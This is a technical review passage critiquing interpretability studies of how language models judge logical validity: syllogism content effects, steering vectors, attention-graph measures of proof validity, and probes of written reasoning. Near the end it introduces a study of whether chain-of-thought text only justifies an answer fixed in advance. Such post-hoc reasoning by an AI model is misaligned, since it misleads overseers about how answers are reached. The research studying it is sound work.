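*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) introduces 1,280 syllogisms in which validity and plausibility vary independently. The two premises can take 64 forms, depending on their quantifiers ("all", "some", "no" or "some … not") and the order of the terms. Each form appears in ten arguments with true conclusions and ten with false ones, built from ten sets of related terms such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines". This design avoids the confound in the study by Sahoo and colleagues, where each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark.

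Ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, labelled each argument "valid" or "invalid". They answered either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the 384 test syllogisms for the two models that the paper discusses most:

| Argument | Conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate | Qwen2.5-32B, written reasoning | Qwen3-14B, immediate |
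|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | plausible | 100.00 | 98.67 | 97.33 |
| Valid | implausible | 60.92 | 93.10 | 60.92 |
| Invalid | plausible | 67.50 | 86.64 | 90.83 |
| Invalid | implausible | 98.04 | 100.00 | 97.06 |

The content effect measures how much more accurate a model is when plausibility points to the right answer. If $A$ is the accuracy on a group, it is

$$\mathrm{CE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\big(A_{\text{valid, plausible}} - A_{\text{valid, implausible}}\big) + \big(A_{\text{invalid, implausible}} - A_{\text{invalid, plausible}}\big)\Big].$$

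For Qwen2.5-32B's immediate answers, this gives an effect of (39.08 + 30.54)/2, or 34.8 points. A model that judged only by plausibility would score 100. Written reasoning lowers the effect to 9.6 points in Qwen2.5-32B and from 21.3 to 1.4 (1.7 in the paper's appendix) in Qwen3-14B. Most of the other models improved similarly, but Qwen3-32B stayed at about 6 points.

A low content effect doesn't show that a model reasons, since a model that always answers "valid" also has a content effect of 0. The dataset also allows a shortcut, because the premises alone determine the label. Only 27 of the 64 premise forms support any conclusion that links the two outer terms. The valid syllogisms all use those 27 forms, and the invalid ones all use the other 37. One rule answers "invalid" if both premises are negative or both start with "some", and "valid" otherwise. It classifies 55 of the 64 forms correctly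 without using the conclusion, and its content effect is about zero.

Bertolazzi and colleagues report accuracy as an average over the four groups. The rule would score about 88% on that measure, a higher score than nine of the ten models got when answering immediately. When the models wrote out their reasoning, all ten beat the rule. To remove the shortcut, the dataset would need invalid arguments that combine one of the 27 useful premise forms with a conclusion that doesn't follow from it.

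### Two similar directions

Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a validity direction as the difference between the model's mean activations on arguments it labelled valid and on those it labelled invalid. They took the activations from the residual stream at the last token before the answer. They computed a plausibility direction the same way, using 1,056 single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines", that the model labelled true or false. Both directions therefore reflect the model's own labels, including the incorrect ones.

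They tested each direction by steering the model away from its original answer, adding the full vector when the model had answered "invalid" or "false" and subtracting it otherwise. This flipped nearly every answer in the late layers of Qwen2.5-32B and almost none in the early layers.

The researchers then compared the two directions in the layers where steering flipped more than 75% of the answers. In the two main models, with and without written reasoning, the average cosine similarity between the validity and plausibility directions was 0.53 to 0.64. (The paper's text gives 0.48 as the lower end.) For comparison, they computed one direction for deciding whether a term is broader or narrower than another, using the same ten sets of terms, and one for deciding whether a request is harmful. The validity direction's cosine similarity with these was between −0.17 and 0.13.

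Adding or subtracting the plausibility vector at some late layers also flipped most validity judgements, and the validity vector did the same to judgements of truth. Every model except Qwen3-4B had at least one layer where steering with the other concept's vector flipped more than 75% of the answers.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it largely follows from the cosine similarity. The full validity vector moves the average "invalid" activation all the way to the average "valid" one. A plausibility vector of the same length, at a cosine similarity of 0.6, moves it 60% of the way, past the midpoint. If the later layers switch between the two answers near the midpoint, many answers will flip.

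A high cosine similarity also doesn't prove that the model confuses the concepts. A model can store two features along overlapping directions and still read each one separately, as the example with plural subjects and furniture showed.

### An affirmative reply

The validity and plausibility vectors might be similar because of the answers instead of the concepts. In a late layer, the activation at the last token before the answer mostly encodes the model's prediction of the next word. "Valid" and "true" both express approval of a statement, so the two vectors may share a component that represents little more than approval.

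The control tasks rule out part of this explanation. They also have two possible answers, so a similarity of 0.6 can't be a general feature of two-way questions. The task with broader and narrower terms shows that overlapping vocabulary alone can't produce that similarity.

The vectors may still contain a trace of a general component for choosing the first answer option. The prompts name "valid", "true", "hypernym" (the broader term) and "harmful" first. The vectors for the first three concepts point towards these options, but the fourth points towards "harmless". Such a component would therefore give the validity vector a positive similarity with the hypernym vector and a negative one with the harmlessness vector. If the paper's caption lists its figures in the same order as the concepts, the reported similarities fit this pattern, although they are small.

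Neither control task requires the model to approve a statement, so the controls don't test whether the validity and plausibility directions are similar because "valid" and "true" both express approval. Researchers could test this by asking whether a sentence is grammatical, with "correct" and "incorrect" as the answers. They could also have the model answer "A" or "B" and switch the meaning of the letters between prompts. If the two directions stayed similar after averaging over both versions, the answer words couldn't be the reason for the similarity.

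### The correlation across models

If overlapping representations cause the bias, models with more similar directions should have larger content effects. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this on 57 combinations of model and prompt. They fitted a regression in which each model had its own starting level. On average, it predicted

$$\mathrm{CE} = -0.260 + 0.188\,z + 0.557\,s,$$

where CE is on a scale from 0 to 1, $s$ is the cosine similarity, and $z$ is 1 for immediate answers and 0 for written reasoning. A cosine similarity higher by 0.1 goes with a content effect about 5.6 points larger. The estimate is statistically significant ($p = 0.017$) but imprecise, with a 95% interval for the coefficient from 0.100 to 1.014.

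Part of this correlation may be built into the method, because the researchers defined the classes by the model's answers. The percentages in the table imply that Qwen2.5-32B classified 169 test arguments as valid when it answered immediately, and 67% of these had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of the 215 it classified as invalid. The difference in means between these groups would therefore have a component along the plausibility direction even if the model represented validity and plausibility along perpendicular directions. If it represented both with equal strength, the resulting cosine similarity would be about 0.29. A larger content effect makes the groups more unbalanced, which by itself raises the similarity.

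This could explain some of the differences between models, but it can't explain most of the similarity. Written reasoning shrinks the gap between the two groups in Qwen2.5-32B from 30 percentage points to 3, yet across all the models the similarity didn't differ significantly with and without written reasoning. Using the correct labels to define the classes would remove the problem, because the dataset balances plausibility across those labels.

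The stable similarity also makes the proposed cause less convincing. Written reasoning removes most of the bias but leaves the directions about equally similar, so similar directions are not enough to produce a large content effect. The model may have reached its answer in the written steps, in which case the last token would only reflect that answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only at this token. They suggest that the bias comes from training texts, in which valid arguments usually have true premises.

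### The debiasing vector

To reduce the bias, Bertolazzi and colleagues took the difference in means between all prompts in the validity task and all prompts in the plausibility task, and added 1.5 times the result while the model judged validity. They chose one layer per model. The table compares immediate answers before and after:

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Content effect, before → after |
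|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.62% → 82.21% | 34.8 → 7.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.54% → 96.70% | 21.3 → 4.3 |

The paper's main results also list Qwen3-14B's accuracy with written reasoning as 96.70%, but its appendix lists it as 98.47%, so one of these figures may be an error. The researchers chose the layer based on its effect on accuracy and bias, and they don't describe a separate validation set for this choice.

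The vector said to separate validity from plausibility contains every average difference between the two kinds of prompt, including whether the prompt has premises and the words "valid or invalid". The same vector is also added to every argument. If the later layers only computed a weighted sum, adding it would make "valid" answers more or less common without changing how much plausibility affects the answer.

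Such a shift could explain much of the improvement in Qwen3-14B, which made most of its mistakes by rejecting valid arguments with implausible conclusions. If answering "valid" more often had corrected all of these mistakes and changed nothing else, accuracy would have risen to 96.3%. The accuracies for the four groups after the intervention would show whether this happened, but the paper reports only the overall results.

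### Steering towards correct answers

*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses about 16,000 syllogisms, which also cover every combination of validity and plausibility. The researchers filled fixed templates with nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and tested eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Linear probes for validity and plausibility both performed best about three quarters of the way through the layers, so the researchers steered the activations there.

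Their measure is also called the content effect, but it averages two differences in accuracy, one between plausible and implausible arguments and the other between valid and invalid arguments of equal plausibility. If we ignore the signs, the immediate answers of Qwen2.5-32B in the table above would score about 19.5 on this measure instead of 34.8. A model that always answered "valid" would score 50 instead of 0. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition that uses a similar measure of content effect (CE) and ranks systems by accuracy divided by $1 + \ln(1 + \mathrm{CE})$.

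They split 2,400 training arguments into those the model judged correctly and those it judged wrongly, and used the difference in mean activation between the two groups as the steering vector. On the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, steering raised accuracy from 58.2% to 73.6% and lowered the content effect from 44.0 to 6.4. It didn't help Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5 3B at any strength.

The vector seems to affect the model's bias toward answering "valid" or "invalid" more than its reasoning. Steering in one direction generally improved accuracy on valid arguments, and steering in the other improved it on invalid ones, as would happen if the vector shifted this bias. Before steering, Llama 3.2 1B scored close to a model that always gives the same answer, which would have an accuracy of 50% and a content effect of 50. Correcting that bias would improve both scores.

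For the models that hadn't responded, the researchers chose the direction of the push separately for each argument. Their method, K-CAST, compares the argument's activation with stored activations from training arguments whose validity is known. If most of the nearest ones come from valid arguments, it pushes the model towards "valid", and otherwise towards "invalid". This raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 77.8% to 92.6% and lowered its content effect from 17.5 to 4.0. On Qwen2.5 3B, accuracy stayed at 85.3%.

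The result for Llama is good evidence that its activations contain information about validity that isn't fully reflected in its answers. But K-CAST gets this information from a classifier trained on labelled examples, then makes the model give the answer the classifier predicts. The training and test arguments also come from the same set of templates, so the classifier could have learned which templates are valid.

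Tests on other tasks gave mixed results. The researchers applied the original steering vectors to ProntoQA, which requires deductions from many premises, and Rulebreakers, which tests whether a model can tell when formal logic and factual knowledge lead to different conclusions:

| Model | ProntoQA, before → after | Rulebreakers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.6% → 53.6% | 40.2% → 38.6% |
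| Gemma 2 9B | 62.2% → 52.2% | 92.0% → 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.6% → 56.4% | 88.2% → 88.2% |

Accuracy improved in two of the six cases and fell in three. If the vectors represented validity in general, they should have helped more consistently with new argument forms. Bertolazzi and colleagues didn't test the vectors on new forms, because all 64 premise forms appeared in both their training and test data.

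*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to remove the content more directly. It trains a small network to turn the activation for a sentence such as "All flowers need water" into the one for "All X need Y", then steers the model towards that abstract activation. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) cites an earlier study that found a circuit for syllogisms and additional attention heads that bias it towards believable conclusions. If that account is correct, part of the bias comes from outside the circuit and may not require overlapping directions for validity and plausibility.

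### One argument on many topics

Another way to separate form from content is to keep an argument's structure and change its subject. In *The Geometry of Reasoning*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to write 30 abstract derivations of 8 to 16 steps, then to rewrite each one for 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, for a total of 2,430 texts. A rule about moisture and thunderclouds in one text has the same logical role as a rule about a company's interest payments in another.

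For each step $t$, the researchers averaged the final-layer residual stream over the step's tokens, with the earlier steps as context. This gives a position $y_t$. The velocity is the change from one step to the next,

$$\Delta y_t = y_t - y_{t-1},$$

and the curvature measures how sharply the path turns. If $u = y_t - y_{t-1}$ and $v = y_{t+1} - y_t$ are two successive changes, it is

$$\kappa_t = \frac{2\sqrt{1 - \cos^2(u, v)}}{\lVert y_{t+1} - y_{t-1} \rVert},$$

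where $\cos(u, v)$ is their cosine similarity. This is 1 divided by the radius of the circle through the three points. For the points $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the two changes are perpendicular and the endpoints are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the curvature is $2/\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

Zhou and colleagues compared texts with the same logical form, the same topic or the same language. They used cosine similarity for positions and velocities, and correlation for the sequences of curvatures. As a control, they shuffled the steps before the model read them. The table gives the results for Qwen3 0.6B:

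| Measure | Same form | Same topic | Same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Position, shuffled | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Velocity | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Velocity, shuffled | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Curvature | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Curvature, shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Results were similar across six models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Position mostly reflects the language, while velocity and curvature are more similar between texts with the same logical form, even when the topic or language differs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models internalise logical structure, and present this as evidence against the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", which repeat patterns without understanding them.

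The result has a simpler explanation. If a position is the sum of a constant part for the topic and language and a part that depends on the step, taking differences between steps cancels the constant part and leaves whatever changes in the same way from step to step. This could be the type of sentence, since texts with the same form have their "if … then" sentences, plain facts and conclusions in the same places.

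The versions also share some wording. In the published example, the sixth step cites steps [1] and [5] in both the weather and finance versions and in their German translations. "If … then" sentences also tend to be longer than plain facts, whatever the topic. Length can affect such measures, as *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* found for paths through activation space during text generation.

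Shuffling the steps doesn't rule this out, because it also changes the order of the sentence types. The shuffling result shows that the similarity depends on the order of the steps, but it doesn't show that the model represents whether one step follows from another.

The dataset contains no deliberately invalid arguments either, since the researchers instructed GPT-5 to make every derivation coherent. They could add some using the same types of sentence. The weather example concludes that thunderclouds develop from the rule "If moisture converges over the city, then thunderclouds develop" and the fact that moisture is converging. An invalid version would keep the rule, state that thunderclouds develop, and conclude that moisture is converging. If velocity and curvature stayed the same, they would track the argument's layout instead of its validity.

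Even then, the method wouldn't give a general measure of validity. It compares texts with others of the same form, so it can't judge an argument whose form is new. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) nevertheless uses curvature similarity to assess how well models preserve logic over 6 to 11 reasoning steps. It finds stable curvature in BERT and pronounced drift in a Qwen model. Without invalid arguments for comparison, it is unclear whether that drift reflects worse logic.

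### Movement through the layers

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, tested similar measures on ordinary benchmarks, but followed activations from layer to layer instead of from step to step. They defined velocity as the size of the change a layer makes to the residual stream, computed it for each possible answer to a question, and checked whether it could identify the correct one. In Llama 3.1 8B, velocity worked better than acceleration or curvature and sometimes beat the model's own accuracy, but not consistently across the four benchmarks. The results for Qwen2.5 14B were even less consistent.

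These measures keep only the size of a change or the angle between two changes, so Damirchi and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on the full vectors of change at every token and layer. They report that it transferred to other benchmarks better than linear probes did, and interpret this as a sign that valid reasoning has a common geometric structure.

However, the correct answer to a commonsense question is usually also the most plausible one, so a classifier could transfer between these benchmarks by detecting plausibility rather than reasoning. Testing the trained network on crossed syllogisms would show which it detects, because a plausibility detector would accept invalid arguments with true conclusions and reject valid ones with false conclusions.

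## Attention-graph measures of valid proofs

*Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026) examines how attention connects the tokens of a mathematical proof, whereas the studies of syllogisms and derivations compared activation vectors. Noël reports that a single number, computed from a model's attention and hidden states, separates valid proofs from invalid ones in seven models without training a classifier. The paper's lay summary for ICML, a machine learning conference, presents this as a way to tell whether a model has reasoned through a problem or produced something that only looks convincing.

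### Tokens as a graph

The nodes of this graph are tokens, not neurons. If $A^{(h)}_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$ in head $h$, the edge between them at a layer with $H$ heads has the weight

$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{2H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(A^{(h)}_{ij} + A^{(h)}_{ji}\big).$$

The graph's Laplacian is the matrix $L = D - W$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix that lists the total weight of each token's edges. It measures how much a signal, meaning one number per token, varies across the graph. For a signal $x$,

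$$x^{\top} L x = \sum_{i<j} W_{ij}\,(x_i - x_j)^2,$$

which is small if strongly connected tokens have similar values.

An eigenvector of $L$ is a signal $u$ that $L$ only rescales, so $Lu = \lambda u$, where $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues vary slowly across the graph, while those with large eigenvalues change sharply between connected tokens, like low and high frequencies in sound. Every signal is a sum of eigenvectors, and its energy (the sum of its squared values) divides among them.

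Take three tokens in a chain, where the first two and the last two are connected with weight 1:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 3, with the eigenvectors $(1, 1, 1)$, $(1, 0, -1)$ and $(1, -2, 1)$. The signal $(1, 1, 1)$ doesn't vary, so all its energy is at eigenvalue 0. Multiplying $L$ by $(1, -2, 1)$ gives $(3, -6, 3)$, so all of that signal's energy is at eigenvalue 3. The signal $(2, -1, 2)$ is the sum of these two signals. Its energy is 9, of which 3 is at eigenvalue 0 and 6 at eigenvalue 3.

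The second-smallest eigenvalue, called the Fiedler value, measures how well connected the graph is. In the chain it is 1. Weakening the second connection to 0.1 lowers it to about 0.15, and removing that connection lowers it to 0, because the graph then splits into two parts. Connecting the first and last tokens of the original chain with weight 1 raises it to 3.

The high-frequency energy ratio (HFER) also uses the hidden states. Each coordinate of the residual stream is a signal on the graph, and projecting all of them on the $m$-th eigenvector gives a list of numbers $\hat{x}_m$. For $N$ tokens, with the eigenvectors sorted by eigenvalue,

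$$\mathrm{HFER} = \frac{\sum_{m > N/2} \lVert \hat{x}_m \rVert^2}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} \lVert \hat{x}_m \rVert^2}.$$

In the chain, the last two eigenvectors count as high-frequency, so the HFER is 0 for $(1, 1, 1)$, 1 for $(1, -2, 1)$ and ⅔ for $(2, -1, 2)$.

Noël hypothesizes that a valid proof leads the model to integrate information across tokens, which should give a high Fiedler value and a low HFER. Neither definition refers to whether one step follows from another, however. Repetitive or predictable text could also produce a well-connected graph in which connected tokens have similar hidden states.

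### Seven models on formal proofs

The proofs come from MiniF2F, a collection of competition problems written in the language of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Noël used 154 valid proofs written by people and 300 invalid ones generated by a model, and later relabelled some of the invalid ones as valid. Each of the seven models, which have 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, read the finished proofs. The table gives the measure that Noël highlights for each model, with layers counted from 0:

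| Model | Measure and layer | Average, valid | Average, invalid | Cohen's $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Fiedler value, 0 | 0.536 | 0.412 | 3.02 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HFER, 11 | 0.106 | 0.187 | 2.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HFER, 30 | 0.170 | 0.333 | 3.00 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Spectral entropy, 0 | 3.317 | 2.401 | 2.93 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | HFER, 26 | 0.236 | 0.405 | 2.43 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Smoothness, 25 | 0.438 | 0.076 | 3.30 |
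| Mistral 7B | Smoothness, 26 | 0.639 | 0.354 | 2.09 |

Spectral entropy measures how evenly the signal's energy is spread over the eigenvectors. Smoothness is 1 minus the ratio of $x^{\top}Lx$ to its largest possible value for a signal with the same energy.

These are very large effects. If both groups had bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, a $d$ of 3 would correspond to an AUROC of 0.98. Accuracy reached 95.6% when the threshold was chosen and tested on the same proofs. Noël also used nested cross-validation, which chooses the measure, layer and threshold on one part of the data and tests them on another. This gave an accuracy of 82.8% to 85.9%, compared with about 57% for always answering "invalid". A single split into training, validation and test data gave 73.6% to 83.5%.

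Noël attributes the gap between these figures to calibration rather than overfitting, because the classifier has only one parameter, its threshold. But choosing the best combination of measure and layer also fits the classifier to the data, and Llama 3.1 8B offers 160 combinations. The method is "training-free" only in the sense that no weights are trained. Accuracy falls to about 50% when a threshold from one model is used on another, so each model needs around 50 labelled proofs to set its own threshold.

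The smoothness results also contain an error. Smoothness is by definition between 0 and 1, but the paper's tables list averages from −0.144 to 1.012, so the calculation must differ from the formula. This matters little for Phi, where HFER reached a $d$ of 3.16, but more for Mistral, where the largest listed HFER effect is only 1.87.

### Human proofs and model proofs

In the original data, any difference between human and model-generated proofs is also a difference between valid and invalid ones. People may prefer different commands, write shorter proofs or lay them out differently. MiniF2F has also been public for years, so the models may have seen some of the human proofs during training.

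Relabelling only slightly reduced the difference in authorship between the two groups. For Llama 3.2 1B, the valid group consisted of 154 human proofs and 51 model-generated ones, and all 249 invalid proofs were still model-generated. A classifier that labelled every human proof valid and every model-generated proof invalid would be correct on 403 of the 454 proofs, or 88.8%. For Qwen2.5 7B, where fewer labels changed, it would reach 92.7%. Classifying proofs by authorship alone would therefore beat the nested cross-validation accuracy for every model in the study.

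Simple attention statistics also separate the original groups. In Llama 3.1 8B, a measure of how strongly each token concentrates its attention on a single other token had a $d$ of 1.76. HFER had a larger effect, which shows that the graph measures capture more of the difference between the groups, but the effect size doesn't identify what that difference is.

### Labels that depend on the method

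Lean can reject a correct proof for technical reasons, such as running out of time. Noël noticed this when inspecting proofs that Lean had rejected but the graph measures classed as valid. Many seemed mathematically correct, so Noël relabelled them and concluded that the method detects "Platonic validity", the coherence of the argument itself, better than Lean does.

Some of Lean's rejections were probably mistaken, but correcting them this way almost guarantees that the method will look better. The only proofs examined are those where a correction would turn one of the method's errors into a success. A correct proof that both Lean and the method rejected stays labeled invalid, so it still counts as a success for the method.

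The number of relabelled proofs also varies by model, from 33 for Qwen2.5 7B to 51 for Llama 3.2 1B and Phi. A proof's validity can't depend on which model processes it, so at least some of the label sets must be wrong. An audit reported in the paper found that 13.7% of the relabelled proofs it examined were incomplete.

The relabelling could have raised accuracy substantially. Llama 3.2 1B's score of 95.6% is about 434 correct classifications out of 454. If the classifier counted all 51 relabelled proofs as valid, the same classifications would match only 383 of the original labels, or 84.4%. To correct the labels fairly, someone who doesn't know the method's output would have to check all 300 rejected proofs, or a random sample of them.

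### Effects in the first layer and in short proofs

Several of the largest effects appear in the first layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, HFER has a $d$ of 2.88 there, almost as high as the 3.00 at layer 30, although Noël describes valid and invalid proofs as indistinguishable in that model's early layers. The first layer can do little to check whether a lemma applies or a calculation is right, but it has access to which tokens the proof contains, how often they recur and how long the text is. Differences in these properties are more likely explanations for the early effect.

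The effect is also smaller for longer proofs, with $d$ falling from 6.69 for one-step proofs to 1.31 for long ones. In one of Noël's examples, the theorem is that 2003 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, and the whole proof is `norm_num`, a command that tells Lean to do the arithmetic. This proof has no chain of steps for a model to follow. If the measure detected how well steps connect, it would not be expected to work best on one-step proofs.

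The decline may also occur because a long invalid proof can contain one bad step among twenty good ones, which would only slightly change a measure averaged over the whole text. The measure would then be weak for long arguments, but it could still be measuring validity. Under either explanation, the figure of 1.31 includes any difference between human and model-generated proofs.

Length can affect the measures. In a chain of tokens with unit weights, the Fiedler value falls from 1 with three tokens to about 0.1 with ten, even though the pattern of connections is the same. Noël reports that accuracy stayed between 87% and 100% in five groups of proofs sorted by length, but doesn't give the share of valid proofs in each group, so always giving the same answer might be about as accurate.

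### Two controls for authorship

Noël tested the authorship explanation in two ways. For the first control, Noël made 40 corrupted versions of valid human proofs by deleting steps or substituting incorrect lemmas. In the last layer of Llama 3.2 1B, average HFER rose from 0.331 for the valid proofs to 0.378 for the corrupted ones ($d = 1.10$). The author was the same in both groups, so this is good evidence that HFER responds to something besides authorship.

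However, corruption accounted for only part of the original difference. In the same layer, the valid and invalid proofs of the main experiment averaged 0.332 and 0.450, so corruption moved proofs about 40% of the way from valid to invalid. The rest of the gap may come from worse errors in the model-generated proofs or from how models write.

Deleting a step or inserting the wrong lemma also makes a proof less coherent. Later steps may refer to something that was deleted, and the new lemma may mention objects that appear nowhere else. To separate these effects, one could compare these edits with equally disruptive ones that leave the proof valid, such as deleting a redundant step or replacing a lemma with an unusual but correct one. If HFER rose just as much after the valid edits, it would be tracking coherence.

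The second control compared 16 model-generated proofs from the relabelled group with 16 random model-generated proofs that had real errors. The last-layer Fiedler value differed between the two groups ($d = 1.30$, $p = 0.002$), while the simple attention statistics had effects close to zero. Noël concludes that those statistics had only detected authorship, and that roughly half of the original graph signal reflects logical structure.

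This comparison is weaker than it looks, because proofs entered the relabelled group only after the graph measures had classed them as valid. The two groups should therefore differ somewhat on those measures, whether or not the measures detect validity. The other graph measures, including HFER, also showed no significant difference. With 16 proofs per group, an effect of about 0.7 would have been significant, so HFER's effect must have been far below the 3.00 of the main experiment. If failing this test means that the simple statistics detected authorship, then much of HFER's success also came from detecting authorship.

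The estimate that half of the signal remains is also unsound, because it compares the 1.30 from the last layer with a value of 3.02 from the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B. A fair comparison would use the same layer and model for both groups.

### Log-probability does as well

A simpler measure is the log-probability the model gives to the proof's text, which reflects how predictable the model finds the text and is used to calculate perplexity. It needs no graph, eigenvectors or choice of layer. In Noël's comparison, log-probability alone separated valid from invalid proofs with an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.962 for HFER.

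This makes it hard to interpret HFER as a sign of reasoning. Predictability depends on familiar wording, repetition and style as well as on whether a step makes sense. In the experiment on short stories with contradictions, perplexity likewise did about as well as the probes in some models. To count as detecting more than predictability, a graph measure would have to separate valid from invalid proofs with the same log-probability.

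One of Noël's experiments suggests that HFER may contain some additional information. Noël used each measure to pick one proof from 16 samples. Choosing by HFER succeeded 34.2% of the time, compared with 29.8% for log-probability. The samples were all a model's attempts at the same problem, so neither human authorship nor topic can explain the advantage. This is the study's most useful result for filtering proofs.

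The result is still modest evidence about validity. With 500 problems, each success rate would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the 4.4-point gap could shrink considerably if the experiment were repeated. Length could also matter, because each added token lowers a proof's total log-probability, which favours short proofs. Comparing HFER with picking the shortest proof, the longest proof, or the one with the highest average log-probability per token would show whether it adds anything beyond these simple rules.

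### Informal mathematics

The effect was much smaller outside formal proofs. Noël tested Llama 3.2 1B on 227 solutions to competition problems from MATH, written in ordinary language, of which 53 were valid. The best measure here was the Fiedler value at layer 14, with a $d$ of 0.78, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71.

A threshold on this measure classified 175 solutions (77.1%) correctly, one more than always answering "invalid" would (76.6%). On a balanced subset of 98 solutions, accuracy was 68.4%, clearly better than guessing. But correct solutions tend to come from easier problems, which may also have shorter and more regular solutions. Comparing correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem would control for problem difficulty.

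Noël suggests that the best measure changes because errors in formal proofs appear as local roughness, which raises HFER, while errors in ordinary language disconnect the text from its premises, which lowers the Fiedler value. This is possible, but Noël proposed it after seeing which measure worked best. Smoothness works best for Mistral, which Noël attributes to the model's sliding-window attention, where each token can attend only to the previous 4,096. This is less plausible, because typical proofs have fewer than 1,000 tokens, so the window excludes nothing, and smoothness is also the best measure for Phi, which has no such window.

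The direction of the effects varies across layers and models. In Llama 3.2 3B, valid proofs have lower spectral entropy than invalid ones at layer 25 but higher entropy at layer 27. Valid proofs are smoother in Phi's late layers but less smooth in the middle layers of the Llama models. A smooth graph in a new model could therefore count for or against a proof's validity.

The effect was nearly as large for errors of calculation ($d = 0.53$) as for errors of logic ($d = 0.56$). Noël sees this as an advantage because the measure works for both, but it also means the measure does not specifically track whether conclusions follow from premises. A solution with a slip such as $7 \times 8 = 54$ can otherwise be perfectly reasoned.

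### Switching off induction heads

Noël also looked for a causal link between the graph measures and the model's computation. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, as in the "Aunt Sally" example above. Noël switched off such heads in Llama 3.1 8B by setting their queries to zero while the model read valid proofs. The Fiedler value rose in layers 4 to 10, which Noël describes as a loss of connectivity.

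The paper defines a higher Fiedler value as better connectivity. One would also expect this rise from the intervention. A head with a query of zero scores all earlier tokens equally, so it spreads its attention evenly and connects each token to every earlier one. The graph consists of attention weights, so changing the heads was bound to change it. The experiment doesn't test whether the model's judgement of a proof, or its ability to write one, depends on the graph's shape.

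### The same measures on number sequences

The result on proofs seems to have no independent replication or published critique so far. But another group has applied closely related measures to text that is neither valid nor invalid. In *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations*, Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 3B comma-separated sequences of three-digit numbers. Some sequences repeated one number, some repeated a cycle of 2 to 64 numbers, and some were chaotic. The researchers generated 20 sequences of each type and measured them at lengths from 100 to 2,000 tokens, using a version of the Fiedler value that corrects for the total weight of each token's edges.

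Among long sequences, the constant and repeating ones had higher Fiedler values and lower HFER than the chaotic ones. Noël associates this pattern with valid proofs, but here it accompanies regularity. HFER also rose with the length of the cycle. Shuffling the numbers in a sequence greatly weakened the differences, so the measures respond to the order of the numbers and not only to how many different numbers appear.

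The values also changed as the model processed more of a sequence. For cycles of 64 numbers, the Fiedler value at first fell, as it did for chaotic sequences, then began to rise at about 400 tokens. One full cycle takes 128 tokens, so the model's attention reflected the pattern only after a few repetitions.

The chaotic sequences are particularly relevant to proofs. Some of them follow the rule

$$x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1 - x_t),$$

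so, apart from rounding, each number follows exactly from the one before. A measure of whether each step follows by a rule should treat these sequences like the repeating ones. Instead, they had the low Fiedler values and high HFER that Noël found in invalid proofs. Bao and colleagues weren't testing Noël's claim, and a model could respond differently to proofs than to numbers. But their results fit the explanation that these measures track how regular or predictable a text is to the model.

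A direct test could keep the proof the same and change the theorem. The command `norm_num` proves that 2003 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, but it can't prove that the remainder is 2. A researcher could write hundreds of such pairs, check them with Lean, and add longer proofs in which one changed number makes a later step fail. The two versions in each pair would have the same author and style, and almost the same tokens. If HFER separated them better than log-probability did, that would be much stronger evidence that it tracks validity.

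## What probes show during written reasoning

In the experiments on proofs, the models only read finished texts. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, where researchers can also look for reasoning. If a model works out its answer in the chain of thought, a probe shouldn't be able to decode the answer at the start, and changing a step should change the result. The steps may only justify the answer if it is already settled when the writing begins.

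### Three ways to get an early answer

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tracked the answers of two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). The questions came from a corrected version of MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Every question in both sets has four options, so predicting the model's answer means predicting a letter.

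The researchers made this prediction in three ways at many points along each chain. One used a probe. A linear probe on a single token did little better than chance, with 31.9% accuracy averaged over all positions, because most tokens in a long chain needn't carry the answer. They therefore used an attention probe, which reads the activations $h_1, \dots, h_t$ of all tokens so far and learns how much weight to give each one. In its basic form, it computes

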